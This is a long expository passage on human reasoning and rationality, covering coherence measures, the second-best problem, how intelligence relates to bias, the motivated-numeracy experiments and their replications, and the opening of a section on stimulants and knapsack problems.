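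Meteorologists have used faster computers both to improve tomorrow's forecast and to publish forecasts for next week, which are less reliable. Competition can also make problems more difficult, because if every investor could think faster, mispriced shares would be harder to find.

The benefit of more speed also depends on habits. A person who became ten times faster but still stopped after 7 steps would make the same error sooner. Lieder and Griffiths note that after a large enough change in a mind's limits, one may have to work out again how best to use its resources.

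### What "near-perfect" measures

Whether a reasoner is near-perfect depends on what one measures. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2018), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. She measures incoherence by how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. For the woman who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, the nearest set is 0.5 and 0.5. Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* lists four ways of measuring the distance. One adds up the gaps, which puts the woman 0.2 away, and another counts only the largest gap, which puts her 0.1 away.

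A coherent person can still be badly wrong. A man who gives rain a probability of 0.99 and no rain 0.01 is coherent, but on a dry day he is much further from the truth than she is. A common way to score accuracy is to take the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), square the differences and add them up, so a perfect score is zero. On a dry day she scores 0.52 and he scores 1.96.

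Staffel thinks rationality is like a language, which is useful even to someone who speaks it imperfectly, and unlike a dream job, which is no use to the runner-up. If the woman moves halfway towards the nearest coherent set, to 0.55 and 0.55, her score improves to 0.505 whether or not it rains. The direction of the change matters, though. If she instead kept 0.6 for rain and lowered no rain to 0.4, she would be perfectly coherent, but her score on a dry day would worsen to 0.72. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's argument needs only a small adjustment. However, some tasks are useful only when done perfectly, such as a proof, which fails to establish its conclusion if one step is invalid.

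Limited reasoners may also have to choose between coherence and good decisions. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, imagines someone who buys the cheapest automatic car on sale. Her preferences never run in a circle, but she will take a car with one safety star over a car with four to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and picks the safer car. Thorstad offers this buyer three cars:

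| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The second buyer prefers A to B because A is safer, and B to C because B is safer, but she prefers C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper. Her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, yet she generally makes better decisions than the first buyer.

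With more thought, she could make good decisions and keep her preferences coherent. If she worked out that each star was worth $1,000 to her, she could subtract $1,000 per star from each price and rank A above B and B above C, so her preferences would no longer form a circle. On Jackson's account, Staffel sees a similar compromise in ordinary belief, where people treat very probable claims as simply true because this makes reasoning easier, even though it leaves them slightly incoherent. A more powerful mind would need such shortcuts less.

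### When removing one fault makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition of the best outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be best. In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) applies this result, known as the second-best problem, to a thinker who can't reach the ideal because of a constraint on which probabilities she can hold together. The best she can do is give one claim a probability of 0.701 and its negation 0.235, although the two should add up to 1. Daoust cautions that the theorem deals with constraints of this kind, not with limits on how much a thinker can compute, so it may not fit many problems of bounded rationality.

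The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo makes a less technical argument that fallible thinkers need rules an ideal thinker would not. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. An ideal reasoner would never check her arithmetic, because she would never make a mistake, but the rest of us sometimes should. Suppose a diner gets one bill in ten wrong but catches nine-tenths of her mistakes by checking, leaving one bill in a hundred wrong. If enhancement halves her mistakes but she stops checking, as an ideal reasoner would, one bill in twenty will be wrong.

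Schwarz agrees with much of this but finds it unclear whether the need for such precautions depends on the real risk of a mistake or on the thinker's evidence about that risk. The two could differ considerably for someone who had just become more intelligent and overestimated the improvement.

Faults can also cancel each other out. Evidence can be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose an editor starts with even odds that a minister will resign, which is a log-odds of 0. She receives four independent reports, each of which should add 1. The right total is 4, or a probability of 98.2 percent. The editor notices only two of the reports but gives each double the weight it should have, so she also gets 4. If a better memory lets her take in all four but she still doubles their weight, she gets 8 and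 becomes 99.97 percent sure. She will then expect to be wrong in about one such case in 3,000, when she will actually be wrong in about one in 56.

If she corrected only the doubling, she would get 2, or 88 percent. Which partial repair leaves her closer to the ideal again depends on the measure. The overconfident answer, 99.97 percent, is within two percentage points of the right one, while the underconfident answer is ten points away. In log-odds, however, the overconfident answer is further off, because 8 is further from 4 than 2 is. If someone offered her a bet that paid £1 if the minister resigned and cost her £1,000 if he stayed, she would accept it at 99.97 percent and lose £17 on average, but at 88 percent she would refuse.

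One could score a thinker on each requirement of rationality separately and combine the results, and the editor's better memory would then count as progress. Jackson reports that Staffel leans towards measuring how far a thinker's probabilities are from the nearest ones that meet all the requirements together. By that measure, the editor has moved away from the ideal. In a passage that Daoust quotes, Staffel accepts that a thinker who cannot meet one requirement must break others as well to minimise her irrationality.

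There is still a good case for approaching the ideal. The editor's faults cancel out only when she misses exactly half of the reports. If she noticed one report she would get 2, and if she noticed three she would get 6, while a reasoner without either fault would get 4 every time. Her faults could match by luck or through feedback. An editor who usually notices half of the reports, and sees how her predictions turn out, might learn to double their strength. A better memory would then mislead her only until she learned to stop doubling. Daoust adds that the second-best problem need not arise when each fault does its damage independently.

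Jackson is disappointed that Staffel offers a way to grade thinkers but no advice on how a particular thinker should change her beliefs. Anyone choosing an enhancement would need such advice, because a drug that improves only memory could leave someone worse off whose forgetfulness compensated for another fault.

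## Are more intelligent people less prone to reasoning errors?

More intelligent people make fewer reasoning errors on average, but their advantage is clear on some problems and undetectable on others. Psychologists can test for this advantage without a drug that improves memory or reasoning, because people already differ in both. Much of this research grew out of Stanovich's attempt to explain why clever people do foolish things.

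### Capacity, disposition and learned rules

Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" in 1993 on the model of dyslexia, which specialists at the time diagnosed in children who read much worse than their intelligence would predict. The comparison makes sense only if people can also reason much worse than their intelligence would predict. Stanovich thinks they can, because intelligence tests mainly measure the capacity to reason. To reason well, a person also needs to be inclined to use that capacity and to know the rules that the problem calls for.

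In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and Richard West (2014) illustrate a failure of inclination with a problem by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but many people say 10 pence, which would make the bat cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Frederick found that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They could do the arithmetic, but they accepted the first answer that came to mind.

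*The cognitive science of rationality* lists, in order, the points at which a person can fail to correct a wrong first answer. In the rare-disease problem, a woman who has never learned to use base rates cannot correct her first answer of 95 percent. If she has learned to use them, she must still notice that the answer needs checking, which is hard because it feels right. Then she must keep working on the correction long enough to count all the healthy people who test positive.

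Suppose 80 percent of people know the rule needed to solve a problem, half of those notice that it applies, and 90 percent of those finish the calculation. Then 36 percent get the right answer. An enhancement that let everyone who starts the calculation finish it would raise that only to 40 percent, but one that made everyone who knows the rule notice when to use it would raise it to 72 percent. People taking an intelligence test already know they face a hard problem, so the test measures how well they finish calculations better than it measures whether they notice that a rule is needed.

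Able people don't always have to correct themselves, though. Thompson et al. (2018) gave 224 people problems in which a stereotype and a statistic suggested different answers, and told them which one to judge by. Half had to answer before a strict deadline. With or without the deadline, people with high cognitive capacity did better when judging by the statistic, while people with low capacity did better when judging by the stereotype. The statistic may be more intuitive than the stereotype for able people.

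### Which errors become rarer with ability

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. Students with higher test scores were just as susceptible to anchoring, just as prone to neglect base rates, and just as reluctant to give up a project they had already spent money on. They also showed as much myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by one's own opinions.

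In a further experiment, more able students did tend to avoid some errors. One was denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10, because eight sounds like more chances. Another was belief bias, which is accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true, as in "All ducks can swim, and mallards can swim, so mallards are ducks." More able students were also better at repeated guessing. If 70 percent of the cards in a pack are red, someone who always guesses red will be right 70 percent of the time, but someone who guesses red only 70 percent of the time will be right 58 percent of the time.

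Experimental design explains part of this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist activist. In a within-subjects experiment, each person sees two statements, that Linda is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who campaigns for feminism, and says which is more likely. The longer statement can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a between-subjects experiment, one group rates the short statement and another rates the long one, and the bias shows up as a higher average rating for the long one. Only people who see both statements have a chance to notice that rating the longer one as more likely conflicts with logic.

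Stanovich and West say that base-rate neglect, framing, anchoring and the Linda error are "quite independent of intelligence" in between-subjects experiments, where each participant sees only one version of a problem. But on a range of probability and scientific-reasoning tasks, they found correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Everyday life often resembles the between-subjects experiments. For example, a surgeon may tell a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die, but seldom gives both figures.

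Still, between-subjects experiments are poor at detecting a modest effect of ability. They don't give each person a bias score, so researchers have to test whether the gap between two groups is smaller among more able people. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes about four times as many people as detecting a single gap of the same size. Some biases that looked independent of intelligence may therefore be weakly linked to it.

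Choices between gambles offer better evidence that ability reduces random error. Economists had long disagreed about whether intelligent people are more willing to take risks. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found no credible correlation between ability and risk aversion after accounting for how the tests were designed. If a test has ten choices, and someone who cares only about the average payout should take the gamble in eight of them, a person who decides by tossing a coin will take it about five times and look timid. If the gamble is the better option in only two of the ten, the same person will look reckless. So more able people made fewer mistakes in getting what they wanted, but their preferences about risk were similar to everyone else's.

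### How strong is the link?

A weak correlation may also be the fault of the tests. The reliability of a test is the share of the differences in its scores that reflects real differences between people instead of noise. Noise in either of two tests hides part of the relation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave ten ability tests and four rationality tests to 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had been to college. The rationality tests had reliabilities of only 0.44 to 0.69. One of them, which set stereotypes against base rates, had a reliability of 0.46, and a pattern-completion test of intelligence had a reliability of 0.81. Even if those two tests measured the same thing, their scores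 would correlate at only 0.61. The observed correlation was 0.33, which implies a correlation of about 0.54 after correcting for measurement error.

Burgoyne and colleagues removed the noise more thoroughly by estimating what several tests had in common. Their correlation between general intelligence and rationality was also 0.54. That is well above the usual correlations for single tasks, but it means intelligence accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in rationality.

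Even this figure has weaknesses. It mostly reflects the Linda-type problems, in which people saw both statements side by side. A card puzzle, on which the average score was 0.74 out of 10, contributed much less. In one version, people see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and must choose two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number would break the rule, but people often choose the 4.

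Burgoyne and colleagues also left out their fourth test, a set of problems like the one about the rare disease, because more able people gave less accurate answers. They took this as possible evidence against a single ability to be rational, but half-learned rules might also explain it. In one problem, the correct answer is 67 percent. Someone who considers the test's accuracy but forgets the base rate will answer 99.5 percent and be off by more than 32 points, while someone who guesses 50 percent will be off by 17.

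Other studies have found a closer relation. In research by Stanovich's own group, scores on a 20-part rationality test correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short test of vocabulary and analogies. Financial literacy is one kind of knowledge that rational choice requires. Callis, Gerrans and colleagues, in *The association between intelligence and financial literacy*, estimate its correlation with intelligence at 0.62, using data on 62,194 people. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, describes research suggesting that irrationality may be little more than low intelligence. That claim is too strong for the broad range of biases, because Burgoyne and colleagues could reject a perfect correlation even after removing the noise.

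The table shows what each correlation would imply for people with an IQ of 130 if both traits follow a bell curve. About 98 percent of the population has a lower IQ.

| Correlation between intelligence and rationality | Typical rationality at IQ 130 | Share who are less rational than the average person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 66th percentile | 34 percent |
| 0.35 | 76th percentile | 23 percent |
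| 0.54 | 86th percentile | 10 percent |
| 0.695 | 92nd percentile | 3 percent |

The top two rows make dysrationalia look more common than it is because they count noise in the tests as irrationality. If the true figure is between 0.54 and 0.7, highly intelligent people with below-average rationality are a minority but not rare.

It is less clear what explains the rest of the differences. Stanovich would expect thinking dispositions to explain a good deal, but Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which these dispositions explained only an additional 3 percent of the differences after the researchers controlled for scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

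Caution may matter more than intelligence. In *Cognitive abilities, monitoring, and control explain individual differences in heuristics and biases*, the people who did best on the bias tasks were good at solving unfamiliar problems, gave less weight to each piece of evidence, and demanded more evidence before deciding. Those three traits accounted for what performance on the different tasks had in common.

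People don't seem to have one general level of bias. In *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, 3,346 people showed an average of about three biases out of ten, but knowing that a person had one bias was little help in predicting which others they had. An enhancement that cured someone of one bias might therefore leave the others unchanged.

### The bias blind spot

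In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several classic biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. People tended to see more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. People with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot, and if anything had a larger one. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

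West and colleagues wrote twice that most biases are less common among more intelligent people. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out to correct a *New Yorker* article that took the study to mean that intelligent people are more biased. An intelligent person may therefore be right to think she is less biased than average on the bat-and-ball problem. She has much less reason to think so about anchoring, and if she assumes it anyway, she is less likely to check her first answer.

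### Does expertise help?

Philosophers have high academic ability and long training in argument, and many have studied the puzzles psychologists use. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 academics from other fields.

One problem concerned a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200 of them, while a risky one had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some people read the options in terms of lives saved, and others in terms of deaths. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky programme when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32 percent when it was about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent. The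 effect was slightly larger for philosophers, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The order of the questions also affected people's answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated diverting it 3.2 on average if they read this case first, and 4.2 if they had just read about pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. That shift is 0.62 standard deviations, and philosophers were as susceptible to it as anyone else.

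Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to reflect, to imagine other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but order and wording swayed them as much as the other participants. Familiarity with the problems, claimed expertise and a previously stable opinion did not detectably reduce these effects either. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated both trolley cases the same rose from 26 to 56 percent when the order changed, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among the other philosophers. With so few specialists and so many comparisons, this is weak evidence that specialists are more easily swayed, but there is no sign that they are less so.

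The psychologist David Mandel objects that the wording effect may be rational. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the safe programme is better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered as much in a second, similar problem, but choices there moved closer to an even split. They also point out that philosophers do unusually well on problems like the bat and ball. Philosophers' skill seems to help when a problem has an answer they can check, but to do little when they must decide how bad something is.

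The study compared experts with other highly educated people, so it cannot show how much more the wording would sway people of low ability. But it shows that large effects can persist despite a doctorate, two or three decades of practice and a direct request to think again.

### From comparing people to enhancing one

If the 0.54 correlation between intelligence and rationality arose entirely because intelligence makes people more rational, raising an average person's IQ by 15 points would move her to about the 71st percentile for rationality. But comparisons between people can't establish that intelligence has this effect. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist will make more mistakes if she speeds up.

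Intelligent people also tend to stay in school longer, where they learn about probability and hypothesis testing. Part of their advantage may come from those lessons, which a drug that improved memory would not provide. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that intelligent people's good statistical intuitions may also come from practice. Someone who suddenly became much more intelligent would still have her old intuitions, although she might learn better ones quickly.

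The comparisons could equally understate what enhancement would do. Most cover only the ordinary range of human ability, and often just the part found at universities. On a puzzle that nearly everyone fails, such as the four-card puzzle, differences between people are little evidence of how a far more capable mind would do. To learn how enhancement affects a person's judgement, researchers have to change her abilities and test her before and after.

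## Do better reasoners use their skill to defend what they already believe?

Better reasoners do defend what they already believe, but the best experiments suggest that they are no more biased than other people. On political questions, people who are good with numbers get more answers right but favour their own side about as much as everyone else does. This is better than some psychologists feared, but it suggests that skill alone is unlikely to remove the bias.

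### Why skill might make bias worse

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and give it up if they can't. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but among men, coffee drinking made no difference. On Kunda's account, inventiveness limits what people can persuade themselves of, so a more inventive person could defend more of what she wants to believe.

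Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. A person in an argument can save effort by looking only for points on her own side, because her opponent will look for the rest. People should therefore be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. This would explain why groups do better than individuals on the four-card puzzle. In a 1998 experiment, about one in ten students solved it alone, compared with three-quarters of small groups. If Mercier and Sperber are right, better reasoning may mainly help someone who thinks alone to defend what she already believes, but it should also help her recognise a good argument from someone else more quickly.

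Loyalty may matter too. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that partisan mistakes do an individual almost no harm. Suppose a mechanic lives in a town where nearly everyone opposes gun control. If he is wrong about whether a handgun ban reduces crime, his one vote won't change the law, but if he contradicts his neighbours he could lose friends and customers. He therefore benefits from using whatever skill he has to find support for the local view, although everyone suffers if the whole country reasons like this. He is sacrificing epistemic rationality for instrumental rationality, so making him better at serving his own ends might make his beliefs less accurate. But he would lose customers only for what he said, so the argument works only if he would find it hard to say one thing and believe another.

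### The gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested their idea on 1,111 American adults, with a problem that researchers have since given to AI systems as well. Some of the participants saw these results from an imaginary study of cities:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall than cities without one. According to the table, crime was less likely to rise in cities with a ban. It rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (74.8 percent) and in 107 of 128 cities without one (83.6 percent). The raw counts make the opposite answer tempting, because 223 is much bigger than 107 and than 75, the number of cities with a ban where crime fell. But the table included more cities with a ban than without one, so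 the comparison has to use percentages.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Two more groups saw the numbers presented as results for a skin cream. Everyone took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

Overall, 59 percent of people got the problem wrong. More numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream problem, whichever answer was right. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more often people who scored seven on the numeracy test would be right than people who scored three. For conservatives, the difference was 21 percentage points when the table showed that crime rose with the ban, but only 3 points when it showed that crime fell.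 For liberals, it was 32 points when the table showed that crime fell and 11 when it showed that crime rose. The 3-point and 11-point differences were not clearly above zero.

Polarisation was greatest among the most numerate. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. This 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true increase could have been small.

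Kahan and colleagues think numerate partisans accepted the tempting answer when it pleased them and did the division only when it didn't. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines this explanation. One difficulty is that politics, on this account, affects only whether a person checks her first answer, and someone with no political loyalty might also check an answer because it surprised her.

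Numeracy did not lower average accuracy, even when the right answer was unwelcome. The gap grew because numeracy raised accuracy more when the right answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome. The experiment therefore does not show that less numerate people were nearer the truth, although it is often cited as the best evidence that skill makes bias worse.

### Does numeracy really increase the bias?

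Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, reported failing to replicate the finding. Their sample was 66 students, of whom 1 percent were conservative. Kahan objected that the study was far too small and too different from his own, and Mark Brandt, a psychologist who has helped write guidelines for replications, agreed. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Steven Sloman answered that each student had solved more problems, which made up for some of the difference in sample size. But Brandt pointed out that extra problems per student don't help much when comparing different kinds of people. Kahan and Ellen Peters then published a reply with a successful replication of their own. *Key Insight*, a list of papers from Kahan's research group, summarises it.

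Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet these objections. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, and one of the original authors confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each person saw the numbers from the original table presented as evidence on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

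People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally whether or not the answer suited them, with a difference of about 0.2 of a percentage point. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest. This reverses the original pattern, in which more numerate people showed more bias, although the contrast could have arisen by chance. Only taxation showed anything like the original pattern, and that could also have been chance.

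Three claims about skill are easy to confuse. Suppose people with poor numeracy get 50 percent of problems right when the correct answer fits their beliefs and 40 percent when it doesn't. The table uses invented figures to show what each claim might mean for highly numerate people.

| Claim | Right when welcome | Right when unwelcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill enlarges the bias | 80 percent | 45 percent | 35 points |
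| Skill leaves the bias unchanged | 70 percent | 60 percent | 10 points |
| Skill removes the bias | 70 percent | 70 percent | 0 points |

The data favour the claim that skill leaves the bias unchanged. Stagnaro and colleagues had the best sample, and their result closely fits this claim. Among earlier studies, they counted one independent replication of the original effect (in Australia), six failed replications and three mixed results. One of the three, a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants, found no general link between numeracy and political bias.

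The answer may still differ by topic. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave 1,207 Swedes tables about refugees and crime, and about gender quotas and company profits. More numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each table and typically took 32, while the others took 56. The extra time made no detectable difference to the bias, so thinking faster might not make people less biased if they can already take as long as they like.

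Numeracy can reduce people's errors without reducing their bias. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but their errors were as biased towards their own attitudes as those of less numerate people.

Stanovich and West also found that more able students were as prone to myside bias as the rest, and in 2013 they and Maggie Toplak concluded that it has very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment behind that conclusion, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 percent said the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51 percent said Germany should ban it.

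Surveys of people's beliefs give more support to the idea that skill divides people. Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which Americans with the most scientific knowledge were the most polarised about climate change and nuclear power. *Key Insight* describes a similar pattern for evolution, with religious and non-religious people more divided among those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Actively open-minded thinking also went with greater polarisation about climate change, although curiosity about science seemed to reduce political bias. The persistence view predicts that the most able people on opposite sides will disagree most, and on these subjects they do. But they could disagree most without reading any one table of data more unfairly, because able people may also follow politics more closely and know better what their own side thinks.

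### Making the problem easier

If people fall back on their politics because the arithmetic is hard, they should do so less when someone does the arithmetic for them. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 2,000 people in Britain, using an imaginary study of whether generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. It compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures traditional and authoritarian attitudes.

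In their first experiment, people saw the table, then saw it again with written instructions for calculating the percentages. The bias fell only slightly. In the second experiment, the percentages appeared in the table itself. Without the percentages, people with high authoritarianism scores were right 64 percent of the time when the study linked generous rules to more extremism, and 31 percent when it linked them to less. With the percentages, these figures were 64 and 62 percent, so the gap fell from 33 points to 2. Among people with low scores, it fell from 19 points to 13.

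This is encouraging, but it comes from only 171 people, the highest and lowest scorers who saw the prayer-room table. No comparison group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may be due to a second look. Other help has raised accuracy without reducing bias. In Yu and Opfer (2024), *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, showing the data on number lines raised the share of right answers from 43 to 56 percent, but it helped as much with the skin cream as with gun control.

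In the two British experiments, people who had instructions could have worked out the right answer only with effort, while people who saw the percentages could hardly miss it. An enhancement that only increases what people can do if they try may be more like the instructions than the percentages.

### Bias or reasonable use of what one already knows?

People who give more right answers when the truth suits their politics may be relying on their prior beliefs about the facts rather than reasoning towards a conclusion they want. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that most of these experiments can't separate these explanations, because liberals and conservatives differ in those beliefs as well as in their loyalties.

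It may seem that priors should not matter, since the question is only what the table shows. Gustafsson and colleagues call the biased answers irrational for this reason. But a person who doesn't trust her arithmetic has some excuse. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a study of handgun bans will find that they reduce crime. She works through the table and gets "increase", but her working is right only 70 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the table really shows an increase is

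(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37 percent

so she should answer "decrease". If her working were right 95 percent of the time, the chance would be 83 percent and she should trust it. With the same prior, then, a more skilled Bayesian would be less biased. She would be as biased as before only if her prior were stronger too. At 97 percent instead of 80, the chance that her careful working was right would be back to 37 percent.

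Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies that measured people's prior beliefs separately from their politics. They found some evidence that better reasoners relied more heavily on what they already believed about the facts, but these reasoners were no more swayed by political identity. Yu and Opfer found the same pattern in an unplanned analysis of 1,000 Americans. It appeared with the skin cream as well as the gun ban, which suggests that political loyalty was not responsible. However, more numerate people in their study did worse than others whenever the right answer was "decrease", even for the skin cream, and none of these theories explains that. Stagnaro and colleagues found no link between numeracy and reliance on priors in their larger sample.

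Using a prior is reasonable only if the prior itself is reasonable. Gustafsson and colleagues note that people may have formed their priors through motivated reasoning, for example by choosing news they would like.

### Can rational people polarise predictably?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people's opinions can diverge even when they know in advance which way each person's opinion will move. Standard Bayesian reasoning rules this out, because someone who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her confidence on average should already have raised it today. Dorst thinks ambiguous evidence is an exception, because it leaves her unsure how she should respond to it.

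In his example, someone tosses a coin and shows her a string of letters with gaps. The letters can be completed to make a word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word or she may have missed it.

Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. A quarter of the time, she will find one and become certain of heads. The rest of the time, by Bayes' rule, her confidence in heads should fall to one in three, which makes her average confidence exactly 50 percent. But some strings look faintly like a word, and she can't tell how much that impression is worth. If it is reasonable for her confidence to fall only to 40 percent on average when she finds no word, her overall average will be 55 percent (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40). Someone who got a word when the coin landed tails would, on average, become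 more confident of tails.

Dorst thinks politics works similarly. People look harder for flaws in studies that contradict their views. When they find a flaw, they know how to interpret it, but when they don't, they can't be sure that the study is sound. People have good reason to search, because each search may make their opinion of that study more accurate, but over many studies the two sides come to disagree more.

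One could object that she knows about the drift and should correct for it. Dorst's answer depends on her being unable to tell, in any particular case, exactly what her evidence supports. In the word example, she would not drift if she never missed a word, because not finding one would prove that there was none. But she would not drift if she never found a word either, so an enhancement that took her from hopeless to fairly good could increase polarisation before a larger one removed it.

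### How to tell these explanations apart

Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs to see whether their politics still mattered. When they accounted for those beliefs, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so political loyalty seems to affect answers in its own right. But a question about someone's opinion on gun control won't capture all of her relevant beliefs, such as which kinds of study she trusts.

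Assigning people a stake at random avoids that problem. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. When the students learned their roles before reading the case, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned them afterwards, only 6 percent failed. The roles were random, so different priors can't explain the difference. The students seem to have interpreted the same case differently because they knew which side they were on.

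The economist Michael Thaler found a way to separate the effects of people's prior beliefs from those of their political motives. He asked people to estimate figures, such as crime figures, by giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. He then told them that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and asked whether this message came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, they had no reason to trust one message more than the other, however strong their opinions. They nevertheless tended to trust the messages that favoured their own party.

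Priors are not the whole explanation. If they were, better arithmetic and shared evidence should gradually bring opponents together. But Thaler's participants had a preference that their priors could not justify, and greater intelligence would not remove the mechanic's risk of losing customers.

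## What have drugs, brain stimulation, training and genetic selection done for human judgement?

Short courses in reasoning have improved people's judgement more clearly than drugs or electrical brain stimulation have. Stimulants mostly make people work longer at a problem, and in one careful trial they also lowered the quality of their work. Choosing embryos by their genes might raise test scores by a few points, but nobody knows what it would do for judgement.

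An enhancement can increase how much people reason or how well they do it. A student who takes a stimulant and revises for six hours instead of four has done more reasoning, but each hour may teach her less. In the model of anchoring described earlier, someone who removes a tenth of her remaining error at each of 10 steps ends with 35 percent of the original error. If a drug led her to take 15 steps but each removed only a twentieth, she would end with 46 percent.

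### Stimulants and the knapsack problem

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 three prescription stimulants and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. The drugs were methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. The order was random, the capsules looked identical, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which. Ninety minutes after taking each capsule, participants attempted eight knapsack problems, twice each.

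In a knapsack problem, a person must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms, and the items are a drill (6 kg, £66), a saw (5 kg, £50) and a lamp (5 kg, £50). The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram. That is the drill, but then nothing else fits, and the contents are worth £66. The saw and the lamp together are worth £100. The participants had four minutes to choose from 10 or 12 items, which allow 1,024 or 4,096 combinations. Knapsack problems are NP-hard, and Bowman and colleagues chose them because many everyday tasks, such as shopping on a budget or planning deliveries, have a similar structure.

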